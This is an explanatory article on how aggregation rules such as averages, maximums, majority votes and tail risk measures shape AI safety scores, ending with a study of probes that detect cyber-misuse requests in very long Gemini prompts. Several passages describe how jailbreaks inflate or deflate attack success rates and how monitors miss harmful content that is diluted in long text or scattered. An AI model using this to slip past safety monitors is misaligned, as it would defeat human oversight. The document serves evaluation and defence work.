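# Aggregation rules in AI safety scoring and the risk tolerance they express

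## How individual judgments become a safety score

A safety score is a number that summarises how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaved in tests for harmful output. The system is usually a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to a written prompt) or an assistant or agent built on one. Developers publish safety scores when they release a model, government institutes use them to assess models, and researchers use them to compare models and the attacks on them.

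To produce a safety score, evaluators send the system a set of prompts, often several times each, and decide whether each reply is harmful. They then apply aggregation rules, which turn several scores or verdicts into one. Examples are the average, the maximum, the majority vote and the rule that a single bad verdict decides the result. One dangerous answer among a thousand harmless ones barely changes the average but determines the maximum. Whoever picks the rule therefore also decides how much a rare failure counts, and so how much risk to tolerate.

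### From prompt to headline number

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an assistant will help with fraud by asking it for an email that would trick an office worker into giving up a password. The assistant replies in four paragraphs: a warning about the law, some remarks on office security, a usable email, and an offer of further help.

The evaluator can score this reply whole or in pieces, such as tokens (the words or word fragments in which a language model writes), windows of tokens, parts of a message, or turns of a conversation. Suppose the four paragraphs receive harm scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the most dangerous. Their average is 0.35 and their maximum is 0.9. The evaluator then applies a cut-off, which Microsoft's *Combining & Stacking Scorers*, a guide to the company's testing toolkit PyRIT, presents as the standard way to turn a severity score into a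 pass or a fail. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same reply, including its usable email, passes under the average and fails under the maximum.

Those scores come from a judge: a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into types) or a language model that decides whether an output is harmful. Judges can disagree widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals. One of them translates the harmful request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Across 150 pairings of a request with a model, a judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases put this attack's success rate at 96.0%, while a language model that followed a detailed grading guide put it at 2.7%. Both procedures counted the attack as successful if any one of four translations worked, so the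 aggregation rule does not explain the gap. Part of the explanation is that the models often translated the request back into English without answering it, and no aggregation rule can correct a judge that counts such responses as harmful. The paper's review of 50 responses from one model found 31 that did this.

An evaluator with several judges needs a rule for when they disagree. Any-of counts the reply as harmful if at least one judge flags it, majority if more than half do, and all-of only if every judge does. If one judge in three objects to the email, any-of flags the reply while majority and all-of clear it. Inspect, the open-source testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has both a "mode" rule that takes the most common verdict and a "majority" rule that requires more than half, according to UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers*. If five judges choosing among four grades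 split two, one, one, one, the mode rule returns the grade with two votes and the majority rule returns no score.

Many judges also give a separate verdict for each category of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or hate speech. If the email scores 0.9 for fraud and zero in nine other categories, the average over the ten is 0.09. The category labels are less precise than they seem. According to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the ranking of models in some categories depends more on which benchmark, or test, is used than on the harm named in the label.

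Some evaluators combine harmful answers and needless refusals into one grade. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that this sets how much one kind of error counts relative to the other, and assumes some share of unsafe requests among the prompts. A larger share of safe requests shifts the grades in favour of permissive models over cautious ones.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the evaluator sends the fraud request five times. One of the five responses is a usable email. Averaging gives a failure rate of 20%, a majority vote gives "safe", and an any-of rule gives "failed".

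Last, the evaluator combines the results across prompts. According to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect combines the runs of each prompt first, then combines the prompts. The order can greatly change the score. If every prompt in a test produces two harmful answers in five runs, a majority vote within each prompt counts no prompts as failing, though 40% of the outputs were harmful.

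Pooling also requires weights. If an assistant fails on none of 90 fraud prompts and five of ten self-harm prompts, its failure rate is 5% when each prompt counts equally and 25% when each category does. Neither weighting necessarily reflects how often users make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) instead weights failure rates by how often each kind of request appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Those frequencies are 5.93% for sexual content and 0.05% for self-harm, so a 1% failure rate in each category gives about 593 failures per million queries for sexual content and five for self-harm. The calculation assumes that the assistant fails on real requests as often as on test prompts, and it counts all failures equally, however severe.

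### Defaults and unstated rules

The fraud request went through five aggregation rules, one each for pieces, judges, categories, attempts and prompts. Readers can learn at most one of these rules from a headline such as "2% of responses were unsafe".

Often nobody deliberately chooses the aggregation rule, because the software has a default. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect averages repeated runs by default. Where it shows a single number for a whole test, that number is by default the first metric of the first score, and the log records which metric was used. lm-evaluation-harness instead takes the first repeat by default and offers averaging as an option, according to its *scoring and metrics*.

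Published papers often leave the aggregation rule unclear. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that definitions of attack success were frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often lacked the calculation. Summaries give even less detail. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. Because that sentence doesn't include the aggregation rule, on its own it could describe slightly worse results on every kind of request or much worse results on just one kind.

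### The quantity behind the number

Safety tests often use two rates that are easy to confuse. The per-sample rate is the share of individual outputs that are harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met under a stated rule. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as the fraud email, and the attacker may get many attempts at it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common rule that counts a goal as met if any permitted attempt succeeds. If there are 50 goals with four attempts each, and exactly one attempt per goal succeeds, then 50 of the 200 outputs are harmful. The per-sample rate is 25%, while the ASR under this rule is 100%.

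Both figures are correct, but they have different estimands. An estimand is the real-world quantity that an evaluator wants a number to estimate. The term is standard in drug trials, where training material from Japan's medicines regulator, PMDA, defines it as "what is to be estimated". A trial that measures survival after two years and one that measures it after three have different estimands, and adding more patients would not change that.

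Suppose a prompt draws a harmful answer 20% of the time and each run is independent. An evaluator who keeps only the first run gets an estimate of either 0% or 100%. Averaging five runs gives an estimate with a standard error (the typical distance between estimate and truth) of about 18 percentage points, and averaging 500 runs cuts that to under 2 points. All three procedures estimate the same 20% rate, so the choice among them affects only precision.

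If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of five answers is harmful is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Repeating the five-run experiment a thousand times would estimate the 67% very precisely but would not bring it closer to 20%. A confidence interval would not resolve this difference, because it only describes the uncertainty around the quantity defined by the rule.

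Real test records show the same effect. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined results from tau2-bench, a benchmark for AI agents. It found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over the single-attempt figure, even though the agents were equally capable under both rules.

More repeats can also lower the reported attack success rate (ASR). *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak prompt only if it succeeds repeatedly, which excludes prompts that got through once by luck, and the ASR can drop sharply as this test gets stricter. So two papers can report an "ASR" over ten tries for the same attack on the same model, one far above the single-try rate and the other far below it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn ASR as separate quantities, and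 warns against joining them into one curve of a model's robustness unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same.

An estimand includes the population of prompts as well as the aggregation rule. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, yet evaluators often publish one figure without making clear which they mean, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report*. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds that a result also depends on the benchmark version, prompting method, computing budget, judge and date. Readers need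 these details to know what a score measures.

### Which way the score points

A harm score rises with danger and a safety score falls with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the safety score is usually 1 minus the harm score. The fraud reply's harm scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 become safety scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8. The worst paragraph is now the minimum, and in general:

max(harm scores) = 1 − min(safety scores)

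If an evaluator switches from harm scores to safety scores but still takes the maximum, the overall score reflects the best paragraph instead of the worst. Averaging avoids this problem because the average safety score is 1 minus the average harm score.

The same problem arises in software that computes the chance of at least one "correct" run in k. If "correct" means that the attack worked, this is a severe test of the assistant. If it means that the assistant behaved safely, one good answer in k is enough to pass. The right score for a refusal also depends on what is being measured. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect by default gives 0 to an empty answer or a detected refusal and includes it in the total. This is appropriate on a mathematics test, or where 1 stands for harm. But where 1 stands for safe behaviour, a refusal to write the fraud email would count as a failure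 unless the evaluator sets up the scoring to credit it.

Yes-or-no verdicts have a version of the same problem that is harder to spot. Negating a verdict turns any-of into all-of. By De Morgan's law, "not (a or b or c)" is the same statement as "not a, and not b, and not c". Majority stays majority under negation when the number of verdicts is odd. If it is not true that most judges flagged an output, then most judges did not flag it. With an even number, this fails when the judges tie.

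This matters in practice for refusal judges. Microsoft supplies a component that inverts any true-or-false verdict, and suggests it for evaluators who have a judge that detects refusals but want "true" when the model did not refuse. Suppose a reply has three parts, and the assistant refuses in the first and complies in the other two. An any-of rule over the parts returns "true" because the assistant refused in at least one part. Inverting the verdict gives "false", because it is false that the assistant refused in no part. An evaluator who reads "false" as meaning the assistant did not comply will record the reply as safe, even though two of its parts comply.

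To establish that the assistant complied in some part, the evaluator has to judge each part for compliance and then apply the any-of rule. Inverting the refusal verdict on each part comes close, but a part without a refusal may not contain any help. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some requests came back translated into English, and these responses were neither refusals nor answers.

### Two assistants with the same rate

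An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. An evaluator tests two assistants, A and B, on the same ten prompts. Each prompt counts equally, every run is independent, and the judge makes no mistakes. Assistant A gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on every prompt. Assistant B always gives a harmful answer on one prompt and never on the other nine.

| | Chance of a harmful answer on prompt 1 | Chance on each of prompts 2 to 10 | Per-sample rate |
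|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Assistant B | 100% | 0% | 10% |

If the evaluator runs each prompt 100 times, each assistant produces 1,000 outputs. About 100 of A's outputs are harmful, spread over all ten prompts, while exactly 100 of B's are harmful, all in response to prompt 1. The per-sample rate cannot distinguish the two assistants, no matter how many runs the evaluator adds, but other aggregation rules rank them differently.

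## What averages, majorities and maximums say about risk

Assistants A and B have the same per-sample rate, and most of the rules that distinguish them come from finance. A bank learns little about how bad next month could be from its average month, so banks and regulators use other formulas, called risk measures, to turn a range of possible losses into one number. Föllmer and Weber (2015) survey them in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*. The same formulas can serve as aggregation rules if harm scores replace losses.

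### From the mean to the maximum

Let x₁, …, xₙ be harm scores that count equally, and let y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ yₙ be the same scores ordered from worst to best.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | The average score |
| Quantile at tail λ | The smallest m such that at most a share λ of the scores exceed m | A level that only the worst λ of scores can exceed |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at tail λ | (y₁ + … + yₖ) / k, where k = λn | The average of the worst share λ |
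| Entropic risk measure | (1/γ) · ln[(e^(γx₁) + … + e^(γxₙ)) / n] | An average that gives high scores extra weight |
| Maximum | y₁ | The worst score |

In finance, the quantile is called "value at risk". For an odd number of scores, the quantile at a tail of 50% is the median. If the scores are verdicts, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, this median is also the majority vote, since it equals 1 exactly when more than half of the verdicts are 1. The CVaR formula in the table works when λn is a whole number. In general, CVaR is the average of the quantiles at all tails from 0 to λ.

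To compute the entropic risk measure, also known as the log-mean-exponential, an evaluator replaces each score x with e^(γx), which enlarges high scores the most. The evaluator then averages the results, takes the logarithm and divides by γ to return to the original scale. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses this measure with γ = 5 to combine harm scores from three judges.

CVaR and the entropic measure each range from the mean to the maximum, depending on one parameter. CVaR equals the mean when the tail is 100% of the scores and the maximum when the tail is small enough to hold only one score. The entropic measure approaches the mean as γ falls towards zero and the maximum as γ grows, and it is never more than ln(n)/γ below the maximum.

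For assistant A's ten rates of 10%, and B's one rate of 100% and nine of 0%, the rules give:

| Rule | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 0% |
| Quantile at a 10% tail | 10% | 0% |
| Mean | 10% | 10% |
| CVaR, worst 50% of prompts | 10% | 20% |
| CVaR, worst 20% of prompts | 10% | 50% |
| CVaR, worst 10% of prompts | 10% | 100% |
| Entropic, γ = 1 | 10% | 16% |
| Entropic, γ = 5 | 10% | 55% |
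| Entropic, γ = 20 | 10% | 88% |
| Maximum | 10% | 100% |

A scores 10% under every rule because all its prompts have the same rate. Depending on the rule, B looks perfectly safe, as risky as A, or ten times riskier. The CVaR of the worst 10% equals the maximum here only because a tenth of ten prompts is one prompt. If B had been tested on 100 prompts and failed on one, the worst 10% would be ten prompts, and the CVaR would be 10% while the maximum stayed at 100%.

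Real systems also change places when the rule changes. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, asked eight models to collect records from a simulated data service that returned errors, duplicates and misleading rows. Each model attempted five tasks ten times each, and the researchers scored every submission from 0 to 1 against the true records. High scores are good on this scale, so the bad tail consists of the lowest ones. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost the same mean:

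| Rule | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Share of runs that cleared 0.9 | 0.720 | 0.600 |
| Mean of the worst 20% of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |

GPT-5 leads in the first two rows and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the last two. GPT-5 reached the high standard more often, but when it fell short it sometimes failed completely. The test measured reliability at a clerical task, so it doesn't show which model is less harmful. The worst-run score is also fragile, because it depends on one run in 50, and further runs could lower it but not raise it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also leads on the mean of the worst 20%, which is based on ten runs.

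### Orness and its limits

An evaluator might want a single number for how close a rule is to the maximum. Ronald Yager proposed one along with a family of rules, the ordered weighted averages (OWA), in 1988. An OWA attaches its weights to ranks, so that the worst score gets the first weight whichever prompt or judge it came from. *A family of OWA operators based on Faulhaber's formulas* (2018) gives the definition, which in the notation used here is:

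OWA = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Putting all the weight on y₁ gives the maximum, putting it all on yₙ gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean. Yager's index, "orness", measures how much a rule resembles a logical "or":

orness = [(n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + 1·wₙ₋₁ + 0·wₙ] / (n − 1)

The maximum has an orness of 1, the minimum 0, and the mean and the median 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, flagging an item if any judge flags it is the maximum, and flagging it only if all judges do is the minimum. A rule that flags an item when at least k of n judges flag it has an orness of (n − k)/(n − 1). With five judges, raising the threshold from one judge to two, and then to a majority of three, lowers the orness from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5.

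Belles Sampera, Merigó Lindahl and colleagues (2013), in *The connection between distortion risk measures and ordered weighted averaging operators*, show that two risk measures from finance, the quantile and the tail average (CVaR), can also be understood as aggregation operators. For ten scores, CVaR has an orness of 0.5 when it averages all ten, 0.78 for the worst five, 0.94 for the worst two and 1 for the single worst. The entropic measure has no fixed orness, because the weight it gives a score depends on the score's size as well as its rank.

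*Generating OWA weights using truncated distributions* (2017) interprets the weights as attitudes to risk, with risk aversion at one end of the orness scale, risk-taking at the other and the average at "a middle level of risk". In safety scoring, which end is more cautious depends on whether the scores measure harm or safety. An orness of 1 means taking the maximum, which is the strictest rule for harm scores but the most lenient for safety scores.

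The index also gives the same value to rules that treat a bad tail very differently. The mean and the median both have an orness of 0.5, yet the mean of B's ten rates is 10% and their median is 0%. B's one bad prompt could be any amount worse without moving the median. Yager's second index, dispersion, measures how evenly a rule spreads its weight:

dispersion = −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ)

For ten scores, the mean has a dispersion of 2.30 and the median, which averages the fifth and sixth scores, has a dispersion of 0.69, so dispersion distinguishes them. But a rule that averages only the best and worst scores has the same orness (0.5) and dispersion (0.69) as the median, yet it gives 50% for B where the median gives 0%. Determining how a rule treats rare failures therefore requires the full list of weights.

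### Coherence, and why a quantile can hide failures

Another way to choose a rule is to decide what properties it should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four, and called a measure with all of them coherent. For a rule R and two uncertain amounts of harm, L and M, the properties are:

- Monotonicity. If L is at least as large as M in every case, then R(L) ≥ R(M).
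- Translation invariance. Adding a fixed amount c to the harm in every case adds c to the result.
- Positive homogeneity. Multiplying all the harm by a positive number multiplies the result by that number.
- Subadditivity. R(L + M) ≤ R(L) + R(M), so combining two sources of harm never produces more measured risk than the two sources measured separately.

The mean, the maximum and CVaR have all four properties, but the quantile lacks subadditivity. Suppose an assistant produces text and images in 100 equally likely sessions. The text does one unit of harm in each of four sessions, and the images do one unit in each of four others.

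| | Sessions with harm | Quantile at a 5% tail | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Images alone | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Text and images together | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Each source does harm in fewer than 5% of sessions, so its quantile is 0. Together they do harm in 8%, so the combined quantile is 1, which is more than the sum of the separate quantiles. CVaR avoids this problem because it is 0.8 for each source and 1 for both together, which is less than the sum of 1.6. Föllmer and Weber prove the general case in the same way, using two events that are each rarer than the threshold but jointly more common than it. In a safety report, a developer could list text and images separately, each with a quantile of 0, and so pass a limit that the whole product would fail.

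The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, so its results depend on the units of the scale. With γ = 5 and rates between 0 and 1, assistant B scores 0.55. If the evaluator records the same rates as percentages from 0 to 100 and keeps γ at 5, B scores 99.5, almost the maximum. Readers therefore need to know the scale to interpret a published γ.

Coherence has critics in finance too. Föllmer and Weber find positive homogeneity questionable, because any position a coherent measure accepts remains acceptable at a million times the size. People who think one disaster is worse than a thousand small accidents with the same total harm have a similar reason to reject it. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that a subadditive capital rule can let the risk of a shortfall rise when two companies merge, although subadditivity rests on the idea that diversification should not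 count as extra risk. The paper also defends the quantile as the most efficient requirement under one reasonable measure of cost. An AI developer holds no capital against harmful answers, so neither argument carries over directly. The case against quantiles in safety scoring rests more on the two-part report, where failures disappear because of how someone divided them up.

An advantage of quantiles is that a few wrong scores barely affect them. Suppose a faulty judge marks every one of assistant A's answers to one prompt as harmful. A's maximum rises from 10% to 100% and its mean from 10% to 19%, while its median stays at 10%. But the median would also stay at 10% if the judge were right and all those answers were harmful. Any rule that responds strongly to a rare failure responds just as strongly to a rare scoring error, so an evaluator who uses the maximum or a narrow CVaR has more reason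 to check the worst outputs by hand.

### Value judgments in the choice of method

None of these properties identifies a single best rule, so someone has to choose one. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether such choices belong to scientists. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid them. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. To use Rudner's examples, people rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Calling an AI system "safe" also means accepting a hypothesis, and the aggregation rule helps determine how many bad outputs the system can produce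 and still be called safe.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists face this risk well before the final verdict, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. One of Douglas's examples is the threshold for statistical significance in animal tests of toxic chemicals. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. Yet researchers usually take the threshold from tradition or from their statistical software. Evaluators who accept the default average in their testing software also let a default set the balance between false alarms and missed harm.

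Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more certainty than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. Even the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. If both receive the probability, each can apply a suitable standard.

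Rudner had anticipated this objection. To report that a probability is 0.9, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.9, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that a purely probabilistic science would look unfamiliar, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. Douglas also argued against the objection. She said that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable mistakes. She added that the public never sees many of the earlier choices, so nobody else can weigh their consequences.

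MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends a version of Jeffrey's position for risk assessment. Analysts can run several models, show how the results change with the assumptions, and pass everything to a formal decision analysis in which the values are stated openly. MacGillivray also asks what authority scientists have to rank social consequences on behalf of the public. In many regulated fields, official rules already fix the methods, including how data are aggregated, which moves responsibility from individual analysts to institutions. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method or general rule can resolve, and that it is best to make the values behind them explicit.

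Jeffrey's proposal works better for aggregation than for most scientific choices, because aggregation comes last and takes almost no work to redo. If an evaluator publishes the ten rates for A and the ten for B, readers can calculate the average or find the worst prompt in seconds, depending on which they care about. Douglas's reply applies more strongly to the steps that readers cannot redo. They cannot recover prompts that the evaluator left out, or a prompt's failure rate from a single run, and they cannot replace the judge without the outputs. Choosing the headline figure also remains a value judgment, since many readers will never look past it.

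### Facts about the threat and attitudes to risk

If two evaluators agree on every fact about a system, its users and its attackers and still prefer different aggregation rules, they may differ in their attitude to risk. But sometimes only one rule is sensible given the facts, so using it doesn't necessarily express a tolerance for risk.

A fraudster who needs one usable phishing email and can try each of the ten prompts once succeeds against assistant A with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and against B with certainty. Even a risk-neutral evaluator, who cares only about the average number of successful frauds, has to apply any-of to the attempts, because the fraudster needs only one success and failed attempts carry no penalty. The same reasoning lies behind hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts produces a harmful output.

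Different kinds of harm call for different aggregation rules. If instructions for a dangerous procedure work only when all four steps are correct, the score should count harm only when all four are correct, which is an all-of rule. If a chatbot insults its users and each insult does about the same damage, the mean is suitable because multiplying the mean harm per conversation by the number of conversations gives the total harm.

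Suppose assistant C does 0.1 units of harm in every session, while assistant D does one full unit in 10% of sessions and none in the rest. Both average 0.1, and no fact about attackers determines which is worse, so the ranking depends on one's attitude to risk. In decision theory, someone who is indifferent between them is risk-neutral, and someone who prefers C is risk-averse. The entropic measure quantifies this preference. Föllmer and Weber show that it equals the certain loss that a person with exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion, would find as bad as the gamble. At γ = 5, D is as bad as a certain harm of 0.55 units per session, more than five times its average.

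C and D have the same numbers as A and B, but the numbers measure different things. The 10% for assistant A is the probability of a harmful answer, whereas the 0.1 for assistant C is an amount of harm that actually occurs. For a request drawn at random from the ten prompts, A and B both have a 10% chance of a harmful answer. If all harmful answers are equally bad, the two assistants offer the same gamble, and even a very risk-averse person has no reason to prefer one. CVaR also rates them equally when the evaluator applies it to single outputs instead of to the rates for each prompt. The worst 10% of outputs are all harmful for both assistants, so both score 100%.

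A preference for A over B therefore needs some other basis. One possibility is that an attacker knows about prompt 1. Another is fairness to the people who have reason to send prompt 1 and get a harmful answer every time. A third is uncertainty about how often real users will send it. Föllmer and Weber give a formula that connects this uncertainty to CVaR. The CVaR of the worst 10% equals the highest average obtainable by reweighting the prompts without increasing any prompt's weight more than tenfold. For B, that means raising prompt 1 from a tenth of all requests to all of them. An evaluator can use CVaR for this reason without being risk-averse in the ordinary sense. Economists distinguish aversion to uncertain probabilities from aversion to risks with known probabilities.

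The maximum also has different justifications, which Jeffrey's remarks on caution help to separate. Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Wald had shown that following it amounts to playing a game against an intelligent and malevolent Nature. Jeffrey called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because Nature is indifferent to what people value, but he allowed that maximum caution might sometimes be right and regretted the lack of an account of when. It is clearly right in safety testing when an attacker searches for an assistant's weakest prompt, because the attacker is an intelligent opponent. If the search finds that prompt, the maximum over prompts is the attacker's success rate. Jeffrey's charge of extreme pessimism still applies when the maximum is used to score risk from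 ordinary users, who aren't looking for weak prompts.

Choosing which threat to measure is partly an empirical question, since evaluators can study how many attempts real attackers make and how skilled they are. It also involves value judgments, such as whether to spend a limited testing budget on attacks by a few determined criminals or on bad advice that millions of ordinary users might receive by accident. These choices can matter more than any attitude to risk. If each attempt on an assistant independently has a 1% chance of success, an evaluator who assumes five attempts will report a 4.9% chance that at least one succeeds, and one who assumes 500 will report 99.3%, even if both are risk-neutral.

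## Scoring a long output piece by piece

An AI agent working on a software project can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one session, and any harm may be in a single paragraph. As a text grows, averaging the scores of its pieces misses more harm, while taking their maximum produces more false alarms.

Suppose a judge gives one of 50 pieces a harm score of 0.95 and the other 49 a score of 0.02. The mean is 0.039 and the maximum is 0.95. The mean would not reach a cut-off of 0.5 until 26 of the 50 pieces scored 0.95. In an output of 500 pieces, one piece at 0.95 gives a mean of 0.022, almost the same as the 0.02 for a harmless output.

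The maximum avoids this dilution, but each extra piece adds a chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags a share p of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, a rule that flags an output when any piece is flagged will flag a harmless output of n pieces with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per piece, it flags 4.9% of harmless 50-piece outputs and 39% of harmless 500-piece outputs. To keep the rate at 1% for 500-piece outputs, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in 50,000.

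Errors within one text are rarely independent, since a judge that misreads one paragraph about chemistry will probably misread the next. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold however the errors are related. If each of n pieces has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole output is at least p and at most n times p. For 500 pieces at 0.1% each, it could be as low as 0.1%, if the errors always fall in the same few outputs, or as high as 50%, if no output contains more than one. Evaluators therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on whole outputs, because they cannot work it out from the rate for pieces.

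### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Developers have tried several compromises. In the table, x₁, …, xₙ are the harm scores of the pieces in order, and rₜ is the rolling mean of the M scores ending at piece t.

| Rule | Formula | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | A short harmful passage in a long text |
| Maximum | The largest xₜ | Harm so thinly spread that no piece scores high |
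| Softmax weighting | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where wₜ = e^(xₜ/τ) / (e^(x₁/τ) + … + e^(xₙ/τ)) | A short passage, if the text is long enough |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest rₜ | Bursts much shorter than the window, and scattered fragments |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | The largest aₜ, where a₀ = 0 and aₜ = αxₜ + (1 − α)aₜ₋₁ | Brief spikes, if α is small |
| Top K windows | The average of the K largest rₜ | Bursts that fill fewer than K windows |

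Softmax weighting is an average in which higher scores count for more. A low temperature τ brings the result close to the maximum, and a high τ brings it close to the mean. The EMA keeps a running score that moves a fraction α of the way towards each new piece's score, so older pieces gradually lose influence.

The next table applies these rules to three outputs of 50 pieces each. One output has a single piece that scores 0.95, another has four neighbouring pieces at 0.95, and the third has four pieces at 0.95 that are far apart. All other pieces score 0.02. The windows are four pieces long, K is 4 and α is 0.5.

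| Rule | One high piece | Four in a row | Four far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Softmax weighting, τ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Softmax weighting, τ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| EMA | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Top K windows | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean, the maximum and softmax weighting ignore the order of the pieces. The other three rules take order into account, and at a cut-off of 0.5 they flag the four pieces when they are next to each other but clear them when they are far apart. This is sensible if isolated high scores are usually mistakes and real harm takes several sentences to express, but it is a weakness if an attacker can persuade the system to scatter the harmful content.

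Softmax weighting with τ = 0.1 gives nearly the same score as the maximum here only because the text is short. If the single piece at 0.95 sits among a million pieces at 0.02, the harmless pieces' tiny weights add up to about 99% of the total, and the score falls to 0.03. The scores from the windowed rules and the maximum would not change.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

The best direct comparison of these rules on very long texts comes from work on probes, which are small classifiers applied to the numbers a language model computes internally for each token. Running a probe takes far less compute than running a second language model over the whole text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These probes score users' messages rather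 than the model's output, but the scores of many tokens must still be combined into one verdict.

For the long-context tests, the researchers surrounded short requests with code until the prompts were close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, and chose the cut-offs without long-context data, so the results show how well each rule works when prompts become much longer.

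| Probe and rule | Long-context attacks missed | False alarms on long benign traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, softmax weighting | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention-trained probe, hard maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention probe, maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |

An attention probe also uses softmax weights, but it learns a separate formula for how much each token counts. The hard maximum takes the highest token score under each of several scoring formulas and adds these scores together. The probe in the last row, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The EMA version follows a proposal in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. With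 α at 0.5, its running score depends mostly on the last few tokens, which helps explain why its errors resemble those of the maximum.

Results on short prompts confirm that length causes much of the error. The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The hard maximum flagged 1.88% of short benign prompts and 43.97% of long ones. If errors were independent, even a hundredfold increase in length would raise the false-alarm rate from 1.88% to 85%. The observed rate is much lower, which suggests that false alarms cluster in certain texts.

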